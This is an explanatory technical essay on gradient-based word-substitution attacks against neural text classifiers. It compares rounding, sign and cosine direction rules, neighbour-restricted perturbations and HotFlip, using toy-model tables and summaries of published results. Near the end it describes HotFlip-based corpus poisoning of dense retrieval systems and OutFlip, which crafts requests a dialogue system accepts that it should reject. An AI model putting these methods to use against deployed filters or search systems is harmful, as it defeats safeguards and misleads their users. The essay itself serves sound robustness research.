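Rounding relies on words with nearby vectors having similar meanings, but words used in similar ways are not always interchangeable. In the sentences about Obama and the President, moving "Illinois" to "Chicago" adds 0.18 to the distance between the sentences, slightly less than moving "media" to "press". Yet "media" and "press" are near-synonyms, while replacing "Illinois" with "Chicago" changes where the event took place. Opposites can also be neighbours, and Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextBugger* that in some sets of word vectors the nearest neighbour of "worst" is "better".

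Rounding returns the word nearest to the perturbed vector, which may not be a neighbour of the original word, so it could change the meaning even if neighbours always had similar meanings. If the perturbation has length L, the original word is at distance L from the perturbed vector, so the nearest word is at most L from that vector. By the triangle inequality, the new word can be up to 2L from the original. For a sign step of 0.40, that limit is about 13.9, more than twice the distance between "cliché" and "TahitiNut".

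An attacker wants a perturbation that changes the word but keeps it similar to the original, and these goals conflict. A short perturbation would guarantee a word with a similar vector, but rounding usually returns the original word. A perturbation long enough to survive rounding can reach words that are not among the original's close neighbours, as Asghar and colleagues found with random noise.

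### Repeating the attack

Li and colleagues used rounding as a baseline for their own attack, TextBugger. TextBugger finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and then tries five small edits on each. Four of these alter characters, for example by inserting a space or swapping two letters, and the fifth replaces the word with one of its five nearest neighbours. The researchers attacked three types of classifier on three collections of texts: long film reviews, short film reviews and online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not.

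| Attack | Success rate | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.5–2.7% | 10% |
| Sign step and rounding | 25.0–41.1% | 4.3–10.6% |
| DeepFool and rounding | 23.9–35.2% | 2.7–11.3% |
| TextBugger | 80.2–95.2% | 4.2–10.8% |

Rounding did far better than random changes, so it preserves some of the information in the gradient. But it succeeded less than half as often as TextBugger while changing a similar share of the words. Most of TextBugger's advantage does not come from choosing better words, since a misspelling usually turns a word into one the classifier doesn't recognise, and replacing whole words was among the least common of the five edits in Li's tests against commercial services. The rounding attacks might also have done better with longer steps, given how much the step size mattered on IMDB.

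Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, removed that uncertainty by tuning the step size. They searched across several orders of magnitude for step sizes that reduced a classifier's accuracy to about 90%, 80% and 70%, then compared the texts that different attacks produced at each accuracy level. They measured overlap with the original using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared words and short word sequences. They scored only texts that had fooled the classifier, because an attack that changed nothing would otherwise get a perfect score.

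The following results are for a convolutional network and Yelp reviews of at most 50 tokens. Its accuracy without an attack was 94.3%. Each cell gives the BLEU score, with the accuracy that remained in brackets:

| Perturbation before rounding | Weak attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 65.9 (92.3%) | 16.3 (82.2%) | 2.4 (71.9%) |
| Gradient step | 89.0 (93.4%) | 20.6 (82.6%) | 7.0 (71.7%) |
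| DeepFool | 68.6 (92.7%) | 17.5 (84.6%) | 5.4 (70.9%) |

The weak gradient step left most of each successful text intact, but lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Attacks that lowered accuracy by about 10 points produced texts that shared little with the originals, and those that lowered it by 70% produced texts that shared almost nothing with them. Xu and colleagues describe the results of the sign and gradient steps as "word salad" and conclude that mapping perturbed vectors directly to words does not work for text.

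These results are compatible with the good examples that Gong and colleagues published. A weak attack produces some successful texts with only a few changes, but these are rare on short reviews, and a longer step that fools the classifier more often also replaces far more words. The problem remained with longer texts. On Yelp reviews of up to 200 tokens, the sign step had a BLEU score of only 13.8 against a different type of classifier, even though the classifier's accuracy was still 92.1%.

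The two sets of experiments are harder to reconcile. Both include the same collection of short film reviews and use the GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens. Li and colleagues report that the sign step fooled a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, on 25.0% of these reviews while changing 6.6% of the words. When Xu and colleagues used the sign step to reduce a similar network's accuracy from 78.8% to 66.3%, the BLEU score was 4.9, which implies that most of the words had been replaced. Their attack took five steps rather than one, which could explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that Li's average includes failed attempts, many of which may have changed very little. Neither set of experiments suggests that rounding is a strong attack, but it remains unclear how much text it has to change.

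### Using rounding to suggest words

Tsai, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification*, also round vectors to words, but they don't apply the rounding to the whole text at once. Their attack adjusts the vectors in small steps until the classifier changes its label. After each step, it rounds every vector and adds the resulting word to a list of candidates for that position, leaving the text itself unchanged at this stage.

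The attack then sorts the positions by the length of their perturbations, since a long perturbation suggests that the classifier is sensitive to that word. Starting with the longest, it takes the most recent candidate for each position, or goes back through the list to an earlier one if that word is too far from the original. After each replacement, it runs the classifier on the new text, and it stops once the label changes or it reaches its replacement limit. The attack therefore measures the effect of real words only, and positions with small perturbations keep their original words.

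Tsai and her co-authors also added two penalties when calculating the perturbation, to keep the new words similar in meaning to the originals. One penalises the length of the perturbation and the other penalises the distance between the original and perturbed vectors. These are the same quantity, so the second penalty only increases the weight of the first. Neither penalty pushes the vectors towards an actual word.

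On 500 IMDB reviews that a convolutional network had classified correctly, the attack succeeded 72% of the time. A greedy search, which works through the text from the beginning and tries the 20 nearest neighbours of each original word, succeeded 65% of the time when it could replace up to a fifth of the words. When it could replace only up to a tenth, its success rate fell to 18%. Tsai and colleagues report that their attack still worked well under that limit. In one review, their attack needed only two replacements, changing "bad acting" to "worse acting" and the exclamation mark at the end to "yes".

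The selective approach also preserved more of the text in Xu and colleagues' experiments. It had a BLEU score of 38.9 when it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy to about 73%, compared with 2.4 to 7.0 for the attacks that rounded every position. Whether it preserved the true label is much less certain. In a survey by Tsai and colleagues, 83% of answers matched the original sentiment, but there were only 15 volunteers and two reviews. Xu's team showed crowdworkers 50 texts from a weak setting of the attack, at which a recurrent network was still 91.7% accurate. The workers gave the original sentiment in 37% of answers and the opposite in 35%, and could not tell in the rest. For unaltered reviews, 86% of answers were correct.

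## Choosing the word that lies in the right direction

A direction rule compares the direction in which the attacker wants to move a word's vector with the direction from that word to every other word. It chooses the word whose direction matches best, however far away that word is. The length of the step therefore doesn't affect the choice, whereas it strongly affects the result of rounding.

In 2016, two years before Gong and colleagues published their rounding attack, Papernot and colleagues used such a rule to attack a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Before choosing any words, they had to work out the gradient of a network that feeds its own output back into itself.

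### Unfolding a recurrent network

As a recurrent network reads a text, it keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates after each word using that word's vector and the previous state. A diagram of this calculation contains a loop, and backpropagation relies on the chain rule, which does not apply directly to loops.

Unfolding removes the loop by writing out every step separately. If each word vector and each state is a single number, a simple recurrent network processes a three-word text as follows:

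h₁ = tanh(u·x₁ + b)

h₂ = tanh(w·h₁ + u·x₂ + b)

h₃ = tanh(w·h₂ + u·x₃ + b)

y = v·h₃ + c

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the words, h₁, h₂ and h₃ the states, and y the output. The letters u, w, v, b and c are parameters, which stay the same at every step, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Its slope is 1 − h² at the point where its output is h, so the chain rule gives

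∂y/∂x₃ = v·(1 − h₃²)·u

∂y/∂x₁ = v·(1 − h₃²)·w·(1 − h₂²)·w·(1 − h₁²)·u

The first word affects the output through two more updates than the third, and each update multiplies the slope by a factor of w·(1 − h²). If these factors are well below 1, the slope for a word early in a long review shrinks to almost nothing, and the attacker learns little about how to change that word. The film review network was an LSTM, a recurrent design with a memory cell that helps keep slopes from vanishing. It also averaged the states from all positions before classifying, so even the first word had a short route to the output.

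The slopes of every output with respect to every input form a table called the Jacobian. In this network each word has 128 coordinates, so each entry in the table is a list of 128 slopes, and a 71-word review has 9,088 slopes for each class. With two classes, the attacker needs only the slopes for the current class, because lowering its probability raises the other's. Papernot and colleagues took the slopes of the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, which makes the calculation more stable.

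For some networks, an attacker can choose the changes using the Jacobian alone. In a second experiment, the inputs and outputs were sequences of ordinary numbers. To alter one output value at step 5 and another at step 8, the researchers mainly changed one input value at step 4 and one at step 6, which had large slopes for those outputs and small slopes for the rest. The Jacobian was enough because they could set the inputs to any number, whereas an attacker changing a film review also has to find a word.

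### The sign rule

The attack on film reviews works like this:

1. Run the classifier on the review x and record its label, y.
2. Make a working copy of the review, x*.
3. Pick a position i in the copy.
4. Find the dictionary word whose vector z minimises ‖sgn(x*[i] − z) − sgn(J(x)[i, y])‖, and put it at position i.
5. Run the classifier on the copy. If the label is still y, go back to step 3. Otherwise stop.

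J(x)[i, y] is the list of slopes for the word at position i and the current class, and sgn replaces each number with its sign, as in the fast gradient sign method. The original paper misplaces the norm bars in this formula. The form above appears in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019).

The slopes point in the direction that raises the score of the current class, so the attacker wants to move the opposite way. The formula therefore subtracts the new word's vector from the old word's. A new word matches perfectly if its vector is lower than the old one in every coordinate with a positive slope and higher in every coordinate with a negative slope.

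In the toy model, the gradient of the score is (2, 1), so both signs are positive, and a perfect replacement for "good" has lower values in both coordinates. The table also gives the cosine between the attacker's desired direction, (−2, −1), and the direction from "good" to each word:

| New word | "Good" minus new word | Matching signs | Cosine | Score of new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair | (0.4, 0.3) | 2 of 2 | 0.984 | −0.7 |
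| dull | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 of 2 | 0.990 | −3.1 |
| awful | (3.0, −0.5) | 1 of 2 | 0.809 | −5.1 |
| decent | (0.2, −0.3) | 1 of 2 | 0.124 | 0.3 |

"Fair" and "dull" tie under the sign rule, although "dull" is three times as far from "good". "Awful" lowers the score the most, but it ranks below both of them, level with "decent". It moves 3.0 in the right direction in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the wrong direction in the second, and the sign rule gives the two moves equal weight. The rule also ignores the classifier's sensitivity, which is twice as high for the first coordinate.

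Ties can also happen in a real dictionary. With 128 coordinates, a word can match between 0 and 128 signs, so 10,000 words share at most 129 different scores. The algorithm does not specify which word to use when several have the best score.

The formula also does not exclude the original word. Subtracting a word from itself gives zeros, and the sign of zero is zero, so the original word differs from the target by 1 in every coordinate. A new word differs by 0 where the signs match and by 2 where they do not. If the norm is Euclidean, the original word's distance from the target is √128 ≈ 11.3, and a new word is closer only if it matches more than 96 of the 128 signs. If the signs were random, the best of 10,000 words would match about 86. Real word vectors are less random, but the formula could still return the original word quite often. Since the attack worked, the code presumably excluded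 the original word or measured the difference in another way.

### The test on film reviews

The dictionary contained 10,000 words that were frequent in the reviews and one entry for all other words. Papernot and colleagues attacked 2,000 reviews and changed the network's label for all of them. They replaced an average of 9.18 words per review, or about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words.

The number of replacements is more informative than the success rate because the loop has no limit and could replace every word in a review before the label changes. A review full of new words with the opposite sentiment would no longer deserve its original label. The attack replaced 9.18 words on average, so it usually stopped long before that point, but the average doesn't show how many reviews needed far more changes.

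All 2,000 reviews came from the network's training data. The network classified 100% of those correctly, compared with 78.21% of the reviews in a separate test set, so it had largely memorised its training data. It's unclear whether this made the attack look stronger or weaker. A network can be more confident about texts it has memorised, which would make their labels harder to change. Either way, the result does not show how many words the attack would have to replace in a new review.

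The average might also depend on the order in which the attack visits the positions, which the paper does not specify. Starting with the words that have the steepest slopes would probably take fewer replacements than going in random order. In the one example that Papernot and colleagues print, the attack replaced the first word of the review, which is consistent with a left-to-right order but does not establish it. The algorithm also uses the slopes from the original review throughout. This saves computation, but after several replacements the slopes may no longer be accurate for the changed text.

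In the example, a negative review begins "I wouldn't rent this one". The attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the network then labelled the review positive. The paper describes the algorithm as "inserting" positive words, although it substitutes them for existing ones. Readers would still understand that the reviewer disliked the film, so the true label is still negative, but the sentence has lost its subject. The rule doesn't check whether the new word can play the same grammatical role as the old one. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave grammar to future work.

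The example also shows that when the attack tries to make a sentiment classifier read a review as more positive, the rule tends to select strongly positive words. One "Excellent" in an odd place does not change a reader's opinion of the review, but nine such words might, and the researchers did not test this with readers. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the attack by changing "best" to "worst" in a favourable review, which also changes the review's true label.

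### Why this is not rounding

Later papers often describe this attack incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of attacks on language models, say it projected perturbed examples onto the closest vector in the embedding space, which would make it a form of rounding. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, say it used the fast gradient sign method and chose the replacement words at random. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, list it among methods that do not use gradients and describe it as swapping words for their neighbours.

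The attack never computes a perturbed vector, so it has nothing to round. It also has no step size, so no setting can make it choose "fair" over "dull" in the toy model, as a shorter step does with rounding. The published example also makes more sense as a choice of direction than as rounding. "I" and "Excellent" are very different words, so a vector would probably have to move far from "I" before "Excellent" became its nearest word.

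The attack used a different rule from rounding, so its success on all 2,000 reviews does not contradict the experiments of Xu and colleagues, in which rounding either barely lowered a classifier's accuracy or destroyed the text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, correctly describe the attack's rule as a search for the word whose difference from the original has signs closest to those of the gradient.

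### Cosine similarity instead of signs

A direction rule does not have to reduce everything to signs. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, choose the word with the highest cosine similarity to the gradient:

t* = argmax cos(E(t) − E(xᵢ), ∇L), over all words t in the candidate list

E(t) − E(xᵢ) is the direction from the original word to the new one, and ∇L is the gradient of the translation loss with respect to the original word's vector. Their cosine similarity depends on how steeply the loss changes along each coordinate and how far the new word moves in each coordinate relative to the others. Only the total distance has no effect.

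In the toy model, the cosine rule breaks the tie between "fair" and "dull". The direction to "dull" is about 8° from the one the attacker wants, and the direction to "fair" is about 10° away, so the rule selects "dull", with a cosine of 0.990 against 0.984. "Awful" now ranks well above "decent". But "dull" changes the true label, and the attacker ends up with it instead of "fair" because of a two-degree difference.

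A replacement word can also be too close to the original. Suppose the vocabulary also contained a word at (0.98, 0.99). It lies exactly in the desired direction from "good", so its cosine is 1 and it would be chosen over every other word. It also matches both signs. But its score is 0.35, barely below the 0.4 for "good", so the classifier would still label the review positive. A rule based only on direction can thus select a word that has almost no effect, or one so far away that it changes the meaning.

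Cheng and colleagues limit these problems with a candidate list. For each position, a language model uses the words on both sides to predict the ten most likely words, and the attack removes the original word from the list. This is much faster than comparing all the words in the vocabulary, and it helps keep the sentence grammatical. For example, a language model would give "awful" a low probability after "a". However, a word that fits the context can still have the wrong meaning, as "dull" does in "a dull film".

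The attack picks positions at random, usually a quarter of the words in the sentence, and changes them in parallel. *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) points out that it computes each replacement independently of the others. It therefore cannot account for how one new word alters the effect of the next, whereas the film review attack at least runs the classifier after every change. Cheng and colleagues trained translation models on the altered sentences and measured how well those models translated. They did not measure how often the words chosen by the cosine rule caused mistakes.

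Wang and colleagues did measure the effect of a direction rule on finished classifiers. They allowed the sign rule to choose only from each word's synonyms, and compared it with their own attack, which also takes into account how far each synonym lies along the gradient. Both attacked the same 200 news articles from a collection with four topics:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Sign rule, synonyms only | Direction and distance, synonyms only |
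|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 87.5% | 72.0% | 37.5% |
| LSTM | 90.5% | 61.5% | 31.0% |
| Two-directional LSTM | 88.5% | 65.0% | 32.0% |

The sign rule was also the weakest of the five attacks they tested on two other collections, one of encyclopedia entries and one of questions from an online forum. It took about 78 times as long as their own attack on average, because it needed many more replacements to change a label.

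These results suggest that ignoring distance makes an attack less effective, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the attack by Wang and colleagues also uses the gradient to decide which position to change first, while the sign rule doesn't specify an order. The experiment does show that the sign rule is much less effective when it has to use synonyms than its perfect record on film reviews would suggest. Some of that record probably came from being free to put a word like "Excellent" anywhere.

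### Building perturbations out of directions to words

In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) allowed only perturbations that consist of movements towards words, rather than computing a perturbation first and then looking for a word in that direction. They built on a training method by Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, which moves every word vector along the loss gradient and trains the model on the result. That method makes classifiers more accurate, but its perturbations do not correspond to any recognisable change in the text.

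For each word in a text, the restricted method finds the ten words with the nearest vectors. It then calculates the direction to each of them as a vector of length 1:

dₖ = (wₖ − w) / ‖wₖ − w‖

where w is the vector of the original word and wₖ the vector of neighbour k. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

r = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₁₀d₁₀

The method chooses the weights that raise the loss the most, subject to a limit ε on the length of the list of weights for the whole text. Finding the exact answer would be too slow, so it takes a single gradient step, as the fast gradient methods do:

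α = ε · g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

The chain rule shows what these weights mean. Increasing αₖ moves the word vector along dₖ, so at the unperturbed text the slope of the loss with respect to αₖ is

gₖ = dₖ·∇L = ‖∇L‖ cos θₖ

where θₖ is the angle between the loss gradient and the direction to neighbour k. At any one position, the weights are therefore proportional to the cosines. The neighbour with the largest weight is the one that the cosine rule would select from the same ten words.

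With "decent" and "fair" as the two neighbours of "good", the weights are proportional to 0.124 and 0.984. The perturbation moves the vector mostly towards "fair" and slightly towards "decent". If ε is 0.2, the vector ends up at about (0.83, 0.90), where the score is −0.04 and the classifier labels the review negative.

Sato and colleagues expected the restriction to make training less effective. A perturbation that combines ten directions can reach only a small part of a space with 256 dimensions. If the directions were random, they would capture about a fifth of the gradient's length, √(10/256) ≈ 0.20. This may be one reason why the restricted method worked best with a larger limit, ε = 15 instead of 5. Yet on most collections, the models made slightly fewer mistakes on ordinary, unaltered texts than those that had trained on unrestricted perturbations:

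| Collection | No perturbations | Unrestricted | Towards ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Electronics reviews | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| RCV1 news stories | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
| DBpedia encyclopedia entries | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

On IMDB, the two kinds of perturbation differ by only ten of the 25,000 test reviews. The gains on the other reviews and the news stories are larger, but on DBpedia the restricted method did worse than no perturbations. Overall, the table supports the claim that restricting the directions does little harm to training. The error rates do not measure whether the perturbations correspond to texts that fool a model.

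### Naming the word

Sato and colleagues interpreted a perturbation as pointing towards the neighbour with the largest weight. In one favourable review, the perturbation of "better" pointed towards "worse". In a test of grammatical error detection, where the model must find the incorrect words in a sentence, the perturbation of the mistaken word "practise" pointed towards "play", the correct replacement.

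Neither direction makes a good attack, though both are easy to understand. The researchers note that changing "better" to "worse" might turn the review negative. Replacing "practise" with "play" removes the error, so a model that stopped marking the word as wrong would be right. A word's nearest neighbours include its opposites and its corrections, and those may be the words that raise the loss the most.

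For comparison, they also labelled each unrestricted perturbation with the word in the whole vocabulary whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to it. The labels were nonsensical, with the perturbation of "practise" pointing towards "UNFORTUNETELY" and that of the end-of-text marker towards "Analyze".

Sato and colleagues attribute the difference to the restriction on the perturbations, but it could also come from the candidate list. They searched ten neighbours for the restricted perturbation and the entire vocabulary for the unrestricted one. The unrestricted perturbation points along the loss gradient, and the restricted method's weights are proportional to the cosines with that gradient. For any given model, searching the same ten neighbours would therefore give the same word for both perturbations. The restriction may change what the model learns during training, but a short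 candidate list is enough to exclude "UNFORTUNETELY".

They also turned some perturbations into text by finding the word with the largest perturbation and replacing it with the word that the perturbation pointed towards. One negative review called the film "this sorry movie", and changing "this" to "that" made the model label the review positive. The change keeps the meaning and grammar intact, so it is a much better adversarial example than "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

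In a less tidy example, the model judged a favourable review to be negative after "The essence of this film" changed to "The essence from THIS film". In the grammar task, the model had correctly marked "choose" as an error in "thank you for having choose". It missed the error when the word became "choosing", which is also wrong, so the true label had not changed. These examples show that the named word sometimes works as a replacement, but Sato and colleagues did not report how often it does.

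### One direction per word

A sum of ten directions is still ambiguous. If a vector moves partly towards "worse", partly towards "improved" and partly away from "nicer", naming only the largest component leaves out much of the movement. The weights can also be negative, as Barham and Feizi point out, so a vector can move away from a neighbour as well as towards it. They were also concerned that the method perturbs every word in the text. Their own version, sparsified projected gradient descent (SPGD), restricts both the directions and the number of words:

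1. Compute an unrestricted perturbation r for every word, along the loss gradient.
2. For each word, find the directions to its 15 nearest neighbours and select the one, u, that has the highest cosine similarity to r.
3. Replace r by its projection onto that direction, (r·u)u, which keeps only the part of the movement that leads towards the selected neighbour.
4. Keep the perturbations at the positions where r was longest and set the rest to zero.

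In the experiments, the last step kept a quarter of the perturbations. Each affected word then moves towards a single neighbour. The other words keep their original vectors, so they need no interpretation.

The gradient step with ε = 0.25 perturbs "good" by (−0.2, −0.1). If the neighbours are "decent" and "fair", SPGD selects "fair", whose direction from "good" is (−0.8, −0.6). The dot product of the perturbation and this direction is 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22, so the projected perturbation has length 0.22 and moves the vector to (0.824, 0.868). The score there is −0.08, and the classifier labels the review negative.

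Barham and Feizi compared the three kinds of perturbation on IMDB reviews. They measured perplexity, which describes how improbable a language model finds a text per word, with lower values for more expected texts. They also trained a classifier with each method and measured its errors on unaltered reviews:

| Perturbation | Perplexity | Increase | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117.93 | – | 7.31% |
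| Unrestricted | 122.53 | 4.60 | 6.42% |
| Weighted sum of neighbour directions | 123.86 | 5.93 | 6.42% |
| SPGD | 119.02 | 1.09 | 6.46% |

SPGD had by far the smallest effect on perplexity and was almost as effective in training. This is a little surprising, because when Sato and colleagues moved each word in only the single best direction, the error rate was 6.64%, hardly better than the 6.74% for random noise. SPGD used a much larger step, more neighbours and fewer words, any of which could explain the better result.

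SPGD's lower perplexity probably comes more from perturbing fewer words than from restricting the directions. It perturbs about a quarter of the words, and it raises perplexity by about a quarter as much as unrestricted perturbations do. The weighted sum, which restricts the directions but not the number of words, made perplexity slightly worse. A quarter of the words is still a lot, about 59 in a test review of average length (236 words).

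These perplexities also probably don't describe texts that anyone could read. The unrestricted method perturbs every word, and Barham and Feizi found that choosing a word for each perturbation could garble a review so badly that its true label was hard to judge. A language model would assign such a text a much higher perplexity than the original, but the measured increase was only 4.60. The model's input was therefore probably the perturbed vectors themselves. If so, the figures show that the vectors stayed close to those of ordinary reviews, which they could do without reaching the vector of another word.

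Barham and Feizi's comment on one of their figures supports this reading. For every position, the figure gives the neighbour the vector moved towards and the word nearest to the vector afterwards. They remark that, with the settings that worked best for training, the vectors from all three methods usually still lie closer to the original word than to any other. Rounding to the nearest word would therefore return most of the original review, while choosing the words the vectors moved towards would produce a different one.

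The same thing happens to "good" in the toy model. "Fair" is 0.5 away, and SPGD moves the vector 0.22 towards it. This is only 44% of the way, so the vector rounds back to "good", even though SPGD selects "fair" and the classifier labels the perturbed vector negative. "Fair" would fool this classifier too, because the classifier's score falls steadily along the whole path. In a real network, the word at the end of the path may have a different effect from a vector less than halfway there. The selected word is therefore an interpretation of the perturbation, and it becomes an attack only if putting it into the text changes the classifier's label.

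## Choosing the word with the largest estimated effect

A direction rule ignores distance, so it can select a word that is too close to have any effect. The first-order estimate multiplies the slope of the loss in the direction of a new word by the distance to that word. This gives the increase in loss that the swap would cause if the slope stayed constant. The attacker then chooses the word with the largest predicted increase. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues developed the best-known attack of this kind in *HotFlip* (2017), originally for classifiers that read text one character at a time.

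### A swap as a vector

HotFlip uses one-hot vectors, which have an entry for every item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the item that is present and a 0 for all the others. If the toy vocabulary is in the order "good", "decent", "fair", "dull", "awful", then "good" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Replacing it with "fair" subtracts 1 from the first entry and adds 1 to the third, so the swap can be written as the vector (−1, 0, 1, 0, 0).

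To estimate the effect of the swap, the attack computes the gradient of the loss J with respect to the one-hot entries and takes its dot product with the swap vector. Only two terms remain:

estimated increase in loss = ∂J/∂x(new) − ∂J/∂x(old)

This is equivalent to a calculation with word vectors. A model looks up a word's vector by multiplying the one-hot vector by the table of word vectors. By the chain rule, the slope for each one-hot entry is therefore E(t)·g, where E(t) is that word's vector and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position. The estimate becomes

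(E(new) − E(old))·g = d·g = ‖d‖‖g‖cos θ

where d is the difference between the two words and θ the angle between d and the gradient. The cosine rule uses only the last factor. At a single position ‖g‖ is the same for every word, so the difference between the two rules is the distance ‖d‖.

For "good", g is (−0.80, −0.40), and the five one-hot slopes are −1.20, −1.16, −0.76, 0.20 and 1.00. Subtracting the slope for "good" from the others gives the estimates:

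| New word | Estimated increase in loss | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|
| decent | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| fair | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| dull | 1.40 | 2.63 |
| awful | 2.20 | 4.59 |

The estimate selects "awful", which the cosine rule ranked third and which changes the true label.

### One backward pass for every swap

An attacker could skip the estimate and run the classifier on every possible swap. Choosing a single replacement would then take about 710,000 runs for a 71-word review and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, as in the film review experiment by Papernot and colleagues. HotFlip needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A matrix multiplication then gives the estimates for all words at all positions. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that this multiplication takes no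 more computation than the step in which a translation model scores its possible output words.

One swap often isn't enough to change the label, and the effect of a second swap depends on the first. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the b highest-scoring altered texts after each swap, computes a new gradient for each, and extends them with another swap. The score of a series of swaps is the sum of their estimated increases in loss, each computed on the text as it was just before that swap. A series of r swaps takes on the order of b × r forward and backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every option would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary.

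The method was very effective on characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics, using a beam width of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters. In more than 90% of cases, the classifier chose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to move an article about the centenary of Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". The attack can also insert and delete characters by treating each edit as a series of swaps. Readers' median accuracy was only slightly lower on the altered articles (85.71%) than on the originals (87.49%).

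### Why the estimate gets worse with distance

In the toy model, the estimate is almost exact for "decent", a quarter too low for "fair" and about half the true value for "dull" and "awful". These errors arise because the loss curves upwards as the score falls. The ranking is still correct, because the score is linear and a lower score always means a higher loss. In a deep network, the slope can change sign on the way to a distant word, so the ranking can be wrong too.

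Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, describe the problem with a Taylor expansion. If C is the classifier's output for the class that the attacker wants and v the original vectors, then

C(v + d) = C(v) + ∇C·d + an error of order ‖d‖²

Doubling the distance can thus quadruple the error. The expansion also relies on the output being smooth, but many networks use functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a slope that jumps at zero. Lei and colleagues add that the vectors of synonyms can be quite far apart, so limiting an attack to synonyms does not guarantee a good estimate.

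One paper compared three ways of choosing replacement words to attack a convolutional network. All three used the same lists of at most 15 paraphrases per word and could replace up to 20% of the words. The first relied on the gradient estimate alone. The second ran the classifier on the candidates and made one replacement at a time. The third, which the paper introduced, used the length of the gradient to pick five positions, then ran the classifier on combinations of candidates for those positions.

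| Texts | Estimate alone | Classifier tests each word | Gradient picks positions, classifier tests words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam and ordinary email | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Relying on the estimate was about seven times as fast as testing each word but succeeded less than half as often. The third method's lead over the second is harder to interpret because the researchers left on a little dropout, which disables random parts of the network. They point out that this noise can hide the effect of a single replacement more easily than that of five.

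A common compromise is to use the estimate to draw up a shortlist and then test the shortlist properly. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated an attack on search systems that works this way. The attacker plants a passage in the collection and wants it to appear in the results for as many queries as possible. Starting from a random 50-token passage, the attack does the following up to 5,000 times:

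1. Pick a random position in the passage.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the passage's similarity to a set of queries, and keep the best 100.
3. Put each of the 100 into the passage and compute the actual similarity.
4. Make the best of these changes if it improves on the current passage.

When the search system was Contriever, a single passage planted among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages appeared in the top 20 results for 80.1% of test questions. With DPR, another search system, a single planted passage appeared in the top 20 for none of the questions, and planting 50 raised this to only 7.0%. The attack can use any token because the planted passage has no original meaning to preserve, so the task is much easier than altering a film review.

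Other work applies the same estimate to different goals. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes using it to swap tokens in a model's written reasoning so that another model learns less from copying it. *OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) reverses the rule to produce requests that a dialogue system should reject but accepts. It replaces the most important word in a request with a dissimilar one, chosen at random from the 1% of the vocabulary with the lowest estimated loss. It then runs the classifier and discards any request whose label has changed, so here too the final selection depends on a real forward pass.

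### How rounding is related to the estimate

Rounding and the first-order estimate look like different methods, but a short calculation connects them. Suppose the attacker moves a word's vector by h·a, where a is the attack direction and h the step size. Rounding selects the word whose difference d from the original minimises

‖h·a − d‖² = h²‖a‖² − 2h(a·d) + ‖d‖²

The first term is the same for every word and can be dropped. Dividing the rest by −2h turns the minimum into a maximum, so rounding selects the word with the highest value of

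a·d − ‖d‖²/(2h)

If a is the gradient of the loss, a·d is the first-order estimate. The second term is a penalty for distance. The original word has d = 0, so its value is zero. When h is small, the penalty makes the value of every other word negative, so the text stays the same. As h grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, and rounding eventually selects the same word as the first-order estimate.

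In the toy model, with a = (−2, −1), the choice passes through four words:

| Word | a·d | ‖d‖² | Step sizes h at which rounding selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0 | below 0.11 |
| fair | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| dull | 3.5 | 2.50 | 0.47 to 1.69 |
| awful | 5.5 | 9.25 | above 1.69 |
| decent | 0.1 | 0.13 | never |

The boundary between "fair" and "dull", for example, is where 1.1 − 0.125/h equals 3.5 − 1.25/h, so h = 1.125/2.4 ≈ 0.47. Putting a = (−1, −1) into the same formula gives the boundaries for the sign step in the section on rounding.

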